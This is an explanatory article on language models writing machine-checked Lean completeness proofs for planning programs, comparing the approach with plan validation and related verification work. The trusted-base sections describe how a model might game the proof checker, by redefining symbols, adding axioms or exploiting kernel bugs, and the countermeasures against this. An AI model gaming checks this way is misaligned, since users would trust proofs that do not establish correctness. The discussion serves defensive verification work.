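5. GPT-5.6-Sol proves the completeness theorem.

The conversion follows fixed rules, and the next section covers whether they are correct. It turns each predicate into a function that returns true or false for given objects. For goals, the function returns one of three values, because a goal can require an atom to be true, require it to be false, or leave it unconstrained.

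The converter also separates the predicates that some action can change from those that no action can change. In Spanner, links belong to the second group. One lemma establishes that no plan changes the second group, so a constraint on links, such as the absence of cycles, remains true in every later state.

After GPT-5.6-Sol writes a program, Lean must first accept the code. The pipeline then runs the program on six small tasks, converts the resulting plans back to PDDL and checks them with VAL. The model can revise the program up to four times. The first version passed in ten domains, and the second passed in the other three.

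The helper lemmas are facts that a person would hardly mention, such as that walking doesn't change what bob is carrying. A Lean proof requires facts like this at almost every step. The prompt for the completeness proof in Spanner contained 35 declarations (definitions, lemmas or theorems) besides the domain encoding and the program. Most of them were presumably helper lemmas.

In the fourth step, the model proves the lemmas for all the action schemas together and has up to five tries.

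### Whole proofs and single lemmas

The researchers first had GPT-5.6-Sol write the entire completeness proof in one reply. If Lean reported an error, or the proof failed a check against cheating, the model received the error message and rewrote the whole proof, up to six times.

One wrong lemma then costs a complete rewrite, which can introduce new mistakes. Suppose a proof needs 40 lemmas and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. The chance that a whole version is correct is

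0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

and the chance that at least one of seven versions is correct is about 62%. If the model could keep the correct lemmas and retry only the others, it would have about two to repair after the first version, and would almost certainly succeed. The real difference is probably smaller, because a model that sees its previous proof can copy the parts that worked.

The second method repairs lemmas one at a time. It adapts an idea from APOLLO, a 2025 system by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh for competition mathematics:

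1. The model writes a sketch that states all the lemmas it expects to need. It proves some of them immediately and marks the rest as unproven.
2. The pipeline splits the sketch into declarations and adds them one by one, running Lean after each.
3. If Lean rejects a declaration, the model revises it, using the error message and the code that Lean has already accepted. It can also insert lemmas missing from the sketch.
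4. In later rounds, the model proves the lemmas it had postponed.

The pipeline accepts the result only when the completeness theorem no longer depends on any unproven lemma. It stops if the model fails to repair the same declaration six times in a row.

The basic method succeeded in seven domains. In the other six, GPT-5.6-Sol first replied that the proof was too complex to write all at once, so the researchers switched to the iterative method, which succeeded in five. This is reasonable evidence that the iterative method works better for long proofs, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The researchers did not run the iterative method on the seven easier domains, and a different prompt might have led the model to attempt some of the harder proofs all at once.

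### Results in 13 domains

The table gives the number of replies the model needed for the completeness proof, the number of declarations it wrote for that proof, and the total time for the program and the proof.

| Domain | Method | Replies | Declarations written | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | basic | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ferry | basic | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Hiking | basic | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery | basic | 3 | 15 | 13 |
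| Grippers | basic | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistics | basic | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | basic | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| Miconic | iterative | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | iterative | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | iterative | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Spanner | iterative | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Rovers | iterative | 45 | 66 | 54 |
| Transport | iterative | no proof | – | – |

The twelve successful domains took just over five hours in total. In each domain, the proof took between 83% and 93% of the time. The times for the iterative method probably exclude the earlier attempts with the basic method.

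None of the seven basic proofs passed checking in its first version. With the iterative method, no declaration in a successful proof needed more than four repairs, and the limit was six.

A proof's length doesn't fully predict its difficulty. The Logistics and Spanner proofs both needed 46 declarations, but the model completed the Logistics proof in three replies and the Spanner proof in 36. The Spanner strategy is very simple, and the paper doesn't explain why its proof was harder. One likely reason is that the Spanner proof has to relate the number of working spanners to the number of loose nuts and show that the walk ends in time. In Logistics, by contrast, delivering one package doesn't use up anything the next package needs.

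The most interesting success is Rovers, for which the new pipeline produced a program and proved it complete. In the earlier Python experiments, the best Rovers program solved only 60% of the test instances, and Rovers was the only one of these 13 domains without a program that the researchers had judged complete by hand. Several things changed between the two experiments, including the language model and possibly the strategy, so the improvement can't be credited to Lean alone.

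Each proof covers only the instances that satisfy its constraints. For example, if the Satellite constraints match the standard generator, the proof doesn't cover instances that start with an instrument already on. An instance of this kind exposed a fault in an earlier Python program.

### The missing proof for Transport

Neither method produced a proof for the Transport program, which had passed all its easy and medium competition tests. This makes a fault somewhat more likely, because a faulty program can't have a valid completeness proof. But the search can also fail when the program is correct and the proof is difficult, which was common in the experiment. The basic method failed in six domains, and the iterative method then proved five of those six programs complete. A failing instance would show that the Transport program is incomplete, but nobody has reported one.

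The researchers don't identify what made Transport difficult. A Transport program has to find routes through a road network without exceeding any truck's capacity. Rovers programs also have to find routes, so route-finding can't be the whole explanation.

Once a program has passed its six tasks, the pipeline keeps it fixed and searches only for a proof. Replacing it with a slower program that has a simpler structure, such as one that carries a single package at a time, might make completeness much easier to prove. This wouldn't weaken the guarantee, because the completeness theorem doesn't require short plans.

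### What the researchers supplied

After the inputs were ready, the pipeline ran without human help. But the inputs contained a good deal of the solution.

The strategies came from the earlier Python experiments. The researchers checked them and revised them where necessary so that the model started from a correct strategy. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can implement and verify a known strategy, not how often it could find one for a new domain. Starting from a correct strategy also explains why the programs needed so few repairs.

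The researchers also wrote the constraints and invariants for each domain by hand, and the times in the table don't include this work. They argue that the invariants add little to the work. Every invariant follows from the actions and the constraints on initial states, so the model could in principle derive it, and stating it sometimes makes another constraint unnecessary. But invariants are often the hardest part of a proof to find, and the paper includes only a simple one, that every nut is tight or loose, so it is difficult to judge how much of the hard work the model did.

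A wrong invariant can make the proof fail, or it can narrow the final theorem without causing an error. Suppose someone claims that bob never carries more than one spanner. Picking up a second spanner breaks this invariant, so the model can't prove that actions preserve it, which reveals the mistake. This is safer than the tool of Cui, Kuang and Liu, which assumes the user's state constraints without proving them. Now suppose someone claims that there are at most ten locations. No action changes the number of locations, so the preservation proof succeeds. But initial states must also satisfy the invariants, so the final theorem would not cover corridors with more than ten locations.

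The choice of domains also favoured success. Besides Minigrid and Visitall, the researchers left out two more of the 17 domains in the earlier experiments: Gripper, because it is very similar to Grippers, and Beluga, because language models struggle to find a planning program for it.

Leaving out Gripper probably made no difference, but the method might well have failed on the other three omitted domains. Of the original 17 domains, 12 now have a proof.

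The converter handles only part of PDDL. It excludes conditions with "or", effects that occur only in certain states, and action costs. Excluding action costs matters less because they don't affect whether a plan is correct. According to Stein and colleagues, supporting more of PDDL would require changing only the part that reads the PDDL files. The proofs could still become harder, since more complicated actions mean more cases to prove.

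Finally, the results come from one language model, and the paper reports one outcome per domain. Language models can give different answers when run again, so another run might find the Transport proof or miss one of the others. "12 of 13" is therefore a rough guide to how often the pipeline would work elsewhere, though this doesn't weaken the proofs already found.

### Earlier machine-checked proofs in planning

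In *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa (2022) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a heuristic rather than a planning program. A heuristic is a function that gives each state a score. If every unfinished state has a possible next state with a lower score, a simple search that always moves to such a state will reach the goal without backtracking.

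Their example is the lift domain Miconic. Each passenger contributes to the score according to their situation:

| Passenger's situation | Points |
|---|---|
| waiting, with the lift on another floor | 5 |
| waiting, with the lift on the same floor | 4 |
| in the lift, not at the destination | 3 |
| in the lift, at the destination | 2 |
| served | 1 |

The proof has to show that some action always lowers one passenger's points without raising anyone else's. If someone is waiting on the lift's current floor, they can board. If someone in the lift has reached their destination, they can get out. Otherwise, no remaining passenger needs the current floor, so the lift can go to a floor where someone is waiting or wants to get out. With n passengers, the total score is at most 5n at the start and exactly n at the end, so the search needs at most 4n actions.

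Isabelle/HOL checked the proof, but people supplied its main ideas. The software set up the environment and the list of cases. The user had to name a suitable action for each case and prove the invariants, and Miconic needed ten of them. The researchers completed the proof only for Miconic and described their framework as work in progress. Four years later, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a Miconic program and its completeness proof in 25 minutes, though people again wrote the constraints and invariants.

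The older result is stronger in one way, because it bounds the number of steps and the completeness theorem doesn't. Abdulaziz and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft with little battery power. Engineers can analyse the domain on the ground, but they need to know in advance how much computation each task will take during the mission.

Other machine-checked work in planning mostly concerns single instances. Traytel (2026), for example, used Isabelle to verify a format for certificates that no plan for a given task costs less than a certain amount. The September 2026 paper appears to be the only one in which a language model writes completeness proofs for whole planning programs across many domains.

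### Verified code outside planning

Proving a planning program complete is a special case of the more general task of writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding when a language model does it. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the specification defines what number a list of binary digits represents. The model has to write a function that adds two such lists, and prove that the result always represents the sum of the two numbers.

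Stein and colleagues distinguish their work from this research on the grounds that a planning program has to be correct for every valid instance, not for one input-output specification. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the addition function also has to be correct for infinitely many inputs, and a completeness theorem is itself a specification, with a valid instance as the input and a correct plan as the output. Planning is different because its specification involves a sequence of actions, each of which changes the state in which the next must be applicable.

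Bursuc and colleagues tested language models in three languages: Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates a program with loop invariants and hints, and an automatic solver tries to prove the formulas generated from the annotated program. In Lean, the programmer has to write more of the proof. With five attempts on most tasks, the models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ somewhat between languages, so only part of the gap may be due to the languages.

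The models could also rewrite the program while working on the proof, which is the freedom that the planning pipeline lacked for Transport.

These figures date from September 2025 and are probably far too low for current models. Progress is best documented on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs in which a model has to restore missing invariants and hints. The original study reported a success rate of about 68%. Bursuc and colleagues later reported 96%, but they counted a program as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the same evaluation, reports about 89% for the best single model. Progress in Lean and Verus is harder to track because, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) points out, neither has a standard benchmark.

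Some individual projects have achieved much more in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude had a published proof to follow, but the result is still far larger than a planning proof with 71 declarations. *log who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes how ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. A larger effort could therefore probably produce the missing Transport proof.

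#### Proofs about existing libraries

Language models can also prove properties of software that was not designed for verification. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on many generated inputs.

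The researchers turned existing tests into theorems. Each test runs part of a library on some input, and the corresponding theorem states that the same code exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and took a few weeks. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. Claude also found and patched bugs during the work.

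Unlike the planning theorems, these hold only for inputs up to a size limit. Testing could never cover the same inputs, since there are about 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes. The limit would hardly matter for planning, because a 64-megabyte problem file can hold about two million atoms.

The more important difference is the property proved, since a planning program that always returns the empty plan never crashes and so would pass. However, the theorems also rule out failed assertions, and the simulator from the section on automatic analysis expresses plan correctness as a series of assertions. A proof that none of these assertions fails on any valid instance under 64 megabytes would prove completeness for every instance of practical size. It would need the same invariants as the Lean proofs and also have to deal with the details of compiled code.

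The Anthropic proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a model of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory. A related project by the security firms Zellic and V12 covers the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux program, which the firms produced using AI models and expert guidance.

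Most language-model planning programs are written in Python, so proving something about one requires a formal description of how Python behaves. Part of this description now exists. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal account of the language. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the interpreter gave the same result as the standard one 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. If a planning program stays within such a subset, someone could prove it complete without first translating it into Lean, but they would still need a formal model of the planning domain.

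## What a checked proof still rests on

When Lean accepts the completeness proof for Spanner, it has checked that one formal statement follows from certain definitions. The program is guaranteed to tighten the nuts only if the following are also correct: the wording of the statement, Lean's kernel, the conversion from PDDL, the software that runs the program, and the description of the world in the domain file and constraints. These make up the trusted base, which is everything the claim depends on that the proof doesn't establish.

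### The statement

A language model that can't prove the completeness theorem may prove something easier instead, and the change can be hard to see. Suppose the model's code redefined the symbol ∧, which means "and", to mean "or". The text of the theorem would stay the same, but it would require only that the plan is executable *or* that its final state satisfies the goal. A program that always returns the empty plan would then count as complete, because the empty plan is always executable.

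Stein and colleagues apply four checks to guard against this and similar tricks:

- no code may change how Lean reads later code, which rules out custom notation and macros
- the file must contain the completeness theorem exactly as the researchers wrote it
- the proof may use only Lean's standard axioms
- Lean must rebuild the whole file from scratch, and its standalone checker must accept the result

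An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the model added an axiom that every plan is executable, the kernel would accept whatever followed from it. Lean also treats an unfinished lemma as an axiom, so a list of the axioms behind the final theorem reveals both problems. The number of lemmas that the kernel has accepted cannot replace this list. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, describes a contribution in which the intended result remained open and none of the 21 kernel-checked theorems helped to prove it.

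The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks the less a user trusts the source of a proof:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The editor's check marks | the kernel has accepted this theorem |
| List of axioms | finds unfinished lemmas and added axioms |
| lean4checker | sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed it |
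| comparator | builds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a separate trusted copy |

The guide recommends comparator for checking malicious proofs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category. Stein and colleagues don't mention using it. They ban custom notation and require the statement to match exactly, which serves part of the same purpose, but running comparator on the finished proofs would be a sensible extra check.

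#### Mistakes in the original statement

None of these checks can detect a mistake the researchers made when they wrote the statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checkers certified a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or assumptions that contradict each other. Half of the 398 were unsound axioms in a single collection. Many warnings are harmless and the versions overlap, so these figures are not error rates.

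One problem concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and by Lean's definition every word has period zero. No word could satisfy the assumption, so the theorem was vacuously true.

Arithmetic is another source of mistakes. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 is 0. If someone wrote the Spanner constraint as "spanners − nuts ≥ 0", it would hold for every instance, including one with two nuts and one spanner. The constraint that Stein and colleagues print avoids this by comparing the two numbers directly.

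A faulty statement can also make a prover look worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A similar defect could explain the missing proof for Transport, though there is no evidence of one.

The audit also covers cases where the testing software accepted something that wasn't a proof. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug in one tactic could make Lean drop a theorem without reporting an error. Because of this bug, at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had never passed Lean's kernel.

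### The kernel

A kernel that accepts one false statement could accept a completeness proof for any program, even a faulty one. Lean's developers fixed five bugs of this kind between July and September 2026.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that wrote the planning proofs, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes another, which worked even against comparator. Openwall (2026) reports that somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda both accepted it, and the list of axioms contained nothing unusual. OpenAI's internal models found the other three faults, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists with their fixes.

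All five faults required deliberately constructed input, so ordinary lemmas about spanners and nuts are very unlikely to trigger one by accident. Deliberate exploitation is a more serious concern. A language model that can find such a fault could in principle use it, and a pipeline that accepts whatever passes the checker rewards doing so.

The best protection is to recheck the finished proofs with a newer version of Lean and with an independent checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can check the whole of Lean's mathematics library and is only 20% to 50% slower than the official one. Independent checkers can still share a fault, as Nanoda shared one of the three faults that OpenAI's models found, but a false proof is much less likely to pass several checkers than one.

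### The conversion from PDDL to Lean

The completeness theorem is about states and actions defined in Lean, but the user's domain is defined in PDDL files. The theorem is useful only if the Lean version of the domain behaves like the PDDL version.

Stein and colleagues argue for this by comparing two ways to get from a PDDL state s to a Lean state. One is to apply an action a in PDDL and convert the result. The other is to convert s and a first, and then apply the action in Lean. Both should give the same state:

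convert(apply(a, s)) = apply_Lean(convert(a), convert(s))

The action should also be applicable in PDDL exactly when its precondition holds in Lean. In mathematical terms, conversion and action *commute*.

For example, the PDDL action "walk from l to l′" requires at(m, l) and link(l, l′). The converter writes one equation for each condition, which holds if the corresponding Lean function returns true. It also adds equations requiring m to be a man and l and l′ to be locations, conditions that PDDL enforces through types. The Lean precondition therefore holds exactly when the PDDL action is applicable.

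For the effects, the converter writes a new version of the function `at`:

```
new_at(x, y) =
    true          if x = m and y = l′
    false         if x = m and y = l
    old_at(x, y)  otherwise
```

This matches the PDDL rule, which deletes at(m, l) and adds at(m, l′). The order of the lines matters when l and l′ are the same place. In that case, PDDL deletes the atom and then adds it again, so the man stays where he is. The Lean function also returns true, because it tests for the added atom first. If the first two lines were swapped, it would return false and the man would have no location.

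If the equation holds for single actions, it also holds for whole plans, by induction on plan length. Goals convert in a similar way, so a plan that is correct in Lean is also correct in PDDL.

#### A proof on paper

Stein and colleagues give this argument in prose, and no machine has checked it. Lean can't currently check it because their Lean files contain no general definition of PDDL to compare the converted domain with. The converter itself is an unverified Python program.

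If a bug in the converter left out the deletion of useable(s) when bob tightens a nut, the kernel would rightly accept a completeness proof for the program that uses the same spanner for every nut.

The pipeline's 78 test plans, six for each of the 13 domains, give some protection because VAL checks them against the original PDDL files and would reject a plan that used the same spanner twice. They would probably expose a missing effect in a common action, but they could miss a mistake that matters only in unusual situations.

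The printed argument also omits PDDL goals that include a predicate no action can change, such as link(gate, shed). Lean goals cannot contain such predicates, so these PDDL goals have no exact counterpart. This hardly matters in practice, because no plan can make or remove a link, but anyone writing a machine-checked proof would have had to deal with it.

#### PDDL in Isabelle/HOL

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) provide the missing definition in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. Their paper, *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, defines a large part of PDDL for all domains at once, whereas the converter of Stein and colleagues generates new definitions for each domain.

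It is also short enough to compare with a textbook. Applying an action takes three lines, compared with 75 in VAL, and defining a valid plan takes 50, compared with 224.

A short definition can still be wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several theorems about it as sanity checks. One is that a well-typed plan never leads to a state with undeclared objects or objects of the wrong type. Another is that the definition agrees with Vladimir Lifschitz's independent account of planning actions. If the definition had contained a serious mistake, these proofs would probably have failed.

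They then wrote an efficient plan validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid under their definition. The PDDL parser and the command-line interface remain unverified. In testing, they also found that VAL accepts some incorrect plans, so the check on the converter is not completely reliable either.

Isabelle's public archive includes the definitions in *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020), and *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to actions with durations. Someone could write a similar definition in Lean and have Lean check, for each domain, that the converted actions agree with it, which would leave only the parser to be trusted. The proofs would mostly be routine case distinctions like the one for `walk`, so a language model could probably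 write them.

### The program that runs

A proof about a Lean function does not apply to a Python program, even one that uses the same strategy. The Python version might recognise objects by their names, as the Ferry program in an earlier section did, or update its record of the state incorrectly. There are three ways to make sure the guarantee applies to the program that runs.

#### Running the Lean program

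A user can run the verified Lean function itself, as the pipeline does on its test tasks. However, the proof is about the function's mathematical definition, not the compiled code that the computer executes. The user therefore also has to trust the compiler and the runtime system, which manages memory while the program runs.

A function's mathematical definition and its compiled code can disagree. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, the mathematical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results in one proof to derive a contradiction, and from it Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's list of axioms revealed the use of compiled code, which requires an extra axiom. The third check of Stein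 and colleagues would have rejected the proof. But that check doesn't help if a planning program calls such a function when it runs, because the program's proof would be valid and the compiled program could still return a wrong plan. The Lean team fixed this fault within five days, and it would not have affected the Spanner program, which doesn't process text.

Faults of this kind seem to be rare. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent tested the verified version of zlib from the previous section with about 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, but it found one in Lean's runtime system, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists as fixed. It also found that a small malformed file could make the program run out of memory, due to a fault in the code that reads archive files, for which nobody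 had written proofs. A planning program has a similar unverified part, which reads the problem file and turns the plan back into PDDL.

#### Time and memory

The completeness theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. Each time bob walks or picks something up, the Spanner program wraps the old `at` function in a new one. After 2,000 of these actions, looking up one object's location can mean going through 2,000 layers. Converted instances are also slow because they test whether an object is a spanner by comparing it with each spanner in turn.

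With 1,000 locations, 1,000 spanners and 1,000 nuts, computing the walk to the gate takes several billion comparisons. Doubling all three numbers multiplies the work by about eight. The program's recursive functions use memory for every object in the list, so on a large enough instance the program could crash and give the user no plan, even though the theorem is true for that instance.

#### Proving two programs equivalent

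If the verified program is too slow, someone can write a faster one and prove that both return the same plan for every valid instance. This is easiest if both programs are in Lean. Abdulaziz and Lammich similarly proved that efficient code for their validator matches their short definition. Isabelle then generated a Standard ML program from that code.

Proving that the Lean program is equivalent to a Python program is harder, because it requires a formal account of Python. Stein and colleagues mention related work by Bhatia and colleagues (2024), who had a language model translate a program and prove that the translation behaves like the original. Running the Python and Lean programs on many instances and comparing their plans is much easier, but it doesn't prove that they agree on other instances. The plans may also differ when both programs are correct, since the programs may use the spanners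 in a different order.

#### Verifying the Python directly

Tools such as Nagini, from ETH Zurich, verify annotated Python code, much as Dafny and Verus verify programs in their own languages. For a planning program, the annotations would have to require that the plan is executable and reaches the goal, so the programmer would also have to define the domain's actions in a form the tool accepts.

Verifying the Python program directly avoids writing a second version, but users must also trust the verification tool's solver and its model of Python. It also needs the same invariants as a Lean proof. This approach makes most sense when a user can't replace an existing program. For a new program, it is simpler to write it in Lean and run that version.

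### The constraints and the domain model

Stein and colleagues based their constraints mainly on instance generators, so the guarantee may not cover another user's corridor if it has a siding or a loop.

The solution is to check that each instance satisfies the proof's constraints before running the program on it. Some constraints are written in Lean as logical statements that a computer can't evaluate directly. For Spanner, someone could write a short function that follows the links and looks for loops, then prove in Lean that the constraint holds for every instance the function accepts. The function would be useful even if it sometimes rejected a valid instance, because the user would then know that the proof might not apply.

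The domain file can also be wrong about the world. PDDL assumes that every action has exactly the effects listed, that nothing else changes the state, and that the initial state is accurate. A real worker might drop a spanner, or a colleague might borrow one. The plan would then fail even though the proof, the program and the conversion were all correct. Finding such mistakes requires comparing the domain file's predictions with what happens when someone carries out the actions.

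A valid proof about a wrong domain file is worth little, so it matters who writes the file. Language models can write one from a description in ordinary language, but Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning. One benchmark is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and newer models may do better, but a person who knows the domain should still check the file first.

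### Does verification only move the risk?

A common objection is that verification only moves the risk of error from the program to the specification. Someone who can make a mistake in a program can also make one in the constraints, and others may be less likely to look for it if the program is labeled "formally verified". The benchmark audit supports this objection, since most of the faulty statements were only a few lines long and many researchers had used them.

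For Spanner, checking every definition behind the theorem would take more reading than the program itself, which weakens the usual argument that a page of constraints is easier to inspect than a program. The program has 99 lines. The five printed constraints take about 20, and the proof needs several more constraints. The model also received 60 declarations, mostly the converted domain, before it wrote the nine that make up the program. But the converter produces most of these definitions by fixed rules, so checking the converter once covers them for every domain.

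A better argument is that people can check constraints one at a time. They can decide whether "every nut is loose at the start" holds for the intended instances without considering the other constraints. To judge a line of a program, they have to consider the lines around it and every pass of every loop. Each line of the Spanner program looks sensible, but proving that the program never runs out of spanners took five lemmas.

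Constraints are also easy to test against real instances, and Grundke and colleagues found mistakes in both this way. Language models can help review the constraints. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between problems and their Lean versions, it found 91% of the known mistakes, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person could easily check all the warnings for a page of constraints, and one careful review serves every later program for the same domain.

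The objection is strongest for the domain file, because neither a proof nor a careful reading can show that real spanners behave as the file describes. Avoiding proofs would not remove this risk, since conventional planners, coverage tests and VAL all rely on the same file, and a wrong action rule would make their results unreliable too.

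## Checking each plan as it is produced

A user who only wants to avoid carrying out wrong plans may not need a completeness proof. In the kind of planning discussed here, the initial state is fully known and every action has exactly the effects listed in the domain file. The program returns the whole plan before anyone carries out the first action, so a validator can check it first:

```
plan = solve(instance), with a time limit
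if the validator accepts plan: carry it out
otherwise: report that no plan is available
```

Checking each plan works for any program, including Python code that nobody has read. It needs no validity constraints, because the validator checks the actual instance, and the same validator works for every domain. If a compiler fault or a misread object name produces a wrong plan, the validator rejects it before it is carried out.

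### What the check guarantees

If the validator is correct, any plan that passes the check solves its instance, whichever program produced it. But the check doesn't guarantee that the user gets a plan. If a program always returns the empty plan, the validator rejects that plan on every instance whose goal isn't already true. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) point out in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that checking a program's outputs can show that they are correct, but only verifying the program itself guarantees completeness.

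Stein, Hodel and colleagues' best configuration averaged 82% coverage, so validation alone would have left a user without a plan for the other 18% of test tasks.

Validation also makes it safe to combine unreliable programs, such as the three Satellite programs, only one of which was perfect. A user could run all three on each instance and keep any plan that passes. This would solve every instance that at least one of them solves, without the user needing to know which program is best.

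### Formally verified validators

VAL sometimes accepts a wrong plan, which breaks the guarantee. Abdulaziz and Lammich also found correct plans that make VAL crash, and others on which INVAL, a validator designed to follow the PDDL definition closely, never finishes. These faults are less serious because the user only loses a correct plan.

Users of the verified validator no longer have to trust the checking algorithm or its data structures. They still have to trust the parser, the formal definition of PDDL, Isabelle, the compiler, the domain file and the description of the initial state. The validator is about as fast as VAL and much faster than INVAL.

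*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* presents a formally verified validator for plans whose actions take time and can overlap. Some conditions in these plans must hold throughout an action, so checking them only at the start isn't enough. For example, a lift's door must stay closed for the whole journey. On plans for domains from the 2014 planning competition, the validator always agreed with VAL. It was slower than VAL, but never took more than a second per plan.

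### Adding a fallback planner

When the validator rejects a plan, the user can give the instance to a conventional planner. An instance has finitely many states, so a planner that searches all the reachable ones finds a plan if there is one. With unlimited time and memory, this combination solves every solvable instance, including those outside the validity constraints. In practice, the planner may run out of either, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of objects.

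How much a fallback helps depends on why the program failed. When Satellite instances started with an instrument already on, the planner LAMA solved nearly all of them, so a fallback would have made up for most of the program's failures. A fallback looks less useful in Spanner, where search with each of six conventional heuristics solved only 30 of 90 tasks (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*).

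#### When the planner reports that no plan exists

A plan validator can't check a report that an instance has no solution. Abdulaziz and Kurz found that Madagascar, a leading planner, sometimes wrongly reports that there is no plan of a certain length.

Their own verified planner translates the question "is there a plan with at most h steps?" into a logical formula and passes it to an ordinary solver. If the solver finds a solution, verified code checks it and turns it into a plan. If the solver reports none, it must supply a certificate, which a verified checker examines. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the solver. However, the verified translation is about ten times slower than Madagascar's, and a negative answer rules out only plans with up to h steps.

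Other certificates show that an instance has no plan of any length. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* provides a checker for them, written and verified in Lean. But Abdulaziz and Kurz note that some planning problems must have impractically long certificates unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

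### Model-written heuristics

Corrêa and colleagues had language models write heuristics for a planner. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Their planner uses greedy best-first search, which repeatedly takes the state with the lowest estimate and generates the states one action away. The planner's own code applies the actions and tests for the goal, and the heuristic affects only the order in which the search explores states. A bad heuristic can therefore make the search slow, but can't make it return an invalid plan.

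In the Spanner instance with two spanners and two nuts, the heuristic written by DeepSeek R1 assigns a spanner to each nut and counts the actions for each nut separately. Each nut needs three walking steps, one pickup and one tightening, so the estimate is 10. The shortest plan has seven actions, because bob walks the route only once. The estimate is too high, but any plan the search finds is still correct.

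A heuristic that crashes or never finishes can still prevent the search from finding a plan. Many searches also discard states with an infinite estimate, which is supposed to mean that the goal is unreachable. If the estimate is wrong, the search may discard the only route to the goal. The researchers' prompt told the model to give every solvable state a finite value, but there was no proof that its heuristic did so.

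For each of eight domains, the researchers generated 25 heuristics and kept the one that performed best on training tasks. With DeepSeek R1's heuristics, the search solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 with a standard heuristic in the same planner. The heuristics cost less than a dollar per domain. In Spanner, they raised the number of solved tasks from 30 to 70 out of 90, so they could be a better fallback there than the standard heuristic. In Sokoban, which has no simple planning program, the search solved 30 tasks with them and 31 with the standard heuristic.

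#### Proving that a plan is as short as possible

Validation can't show that a plan is the shortest one. The A* search algorithm guarantees a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write such heuristics together with Lean proofs.

Each proof shows that the heuristic is zero at every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than one. If a state has the value 7, reaching the goal must therefore take at least seven actions. The Spanner heuristic is

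L + max(0, L − C) + D

where L is the number of loose nuts, C the number of working spanners that bob carries, and D his distance from the gate. At the start of the small example, this gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the exact length of the shortest plan. If bob walks past the first spanner, the heuristic detects that too few spanners remain within reach, and the search abandons that route.

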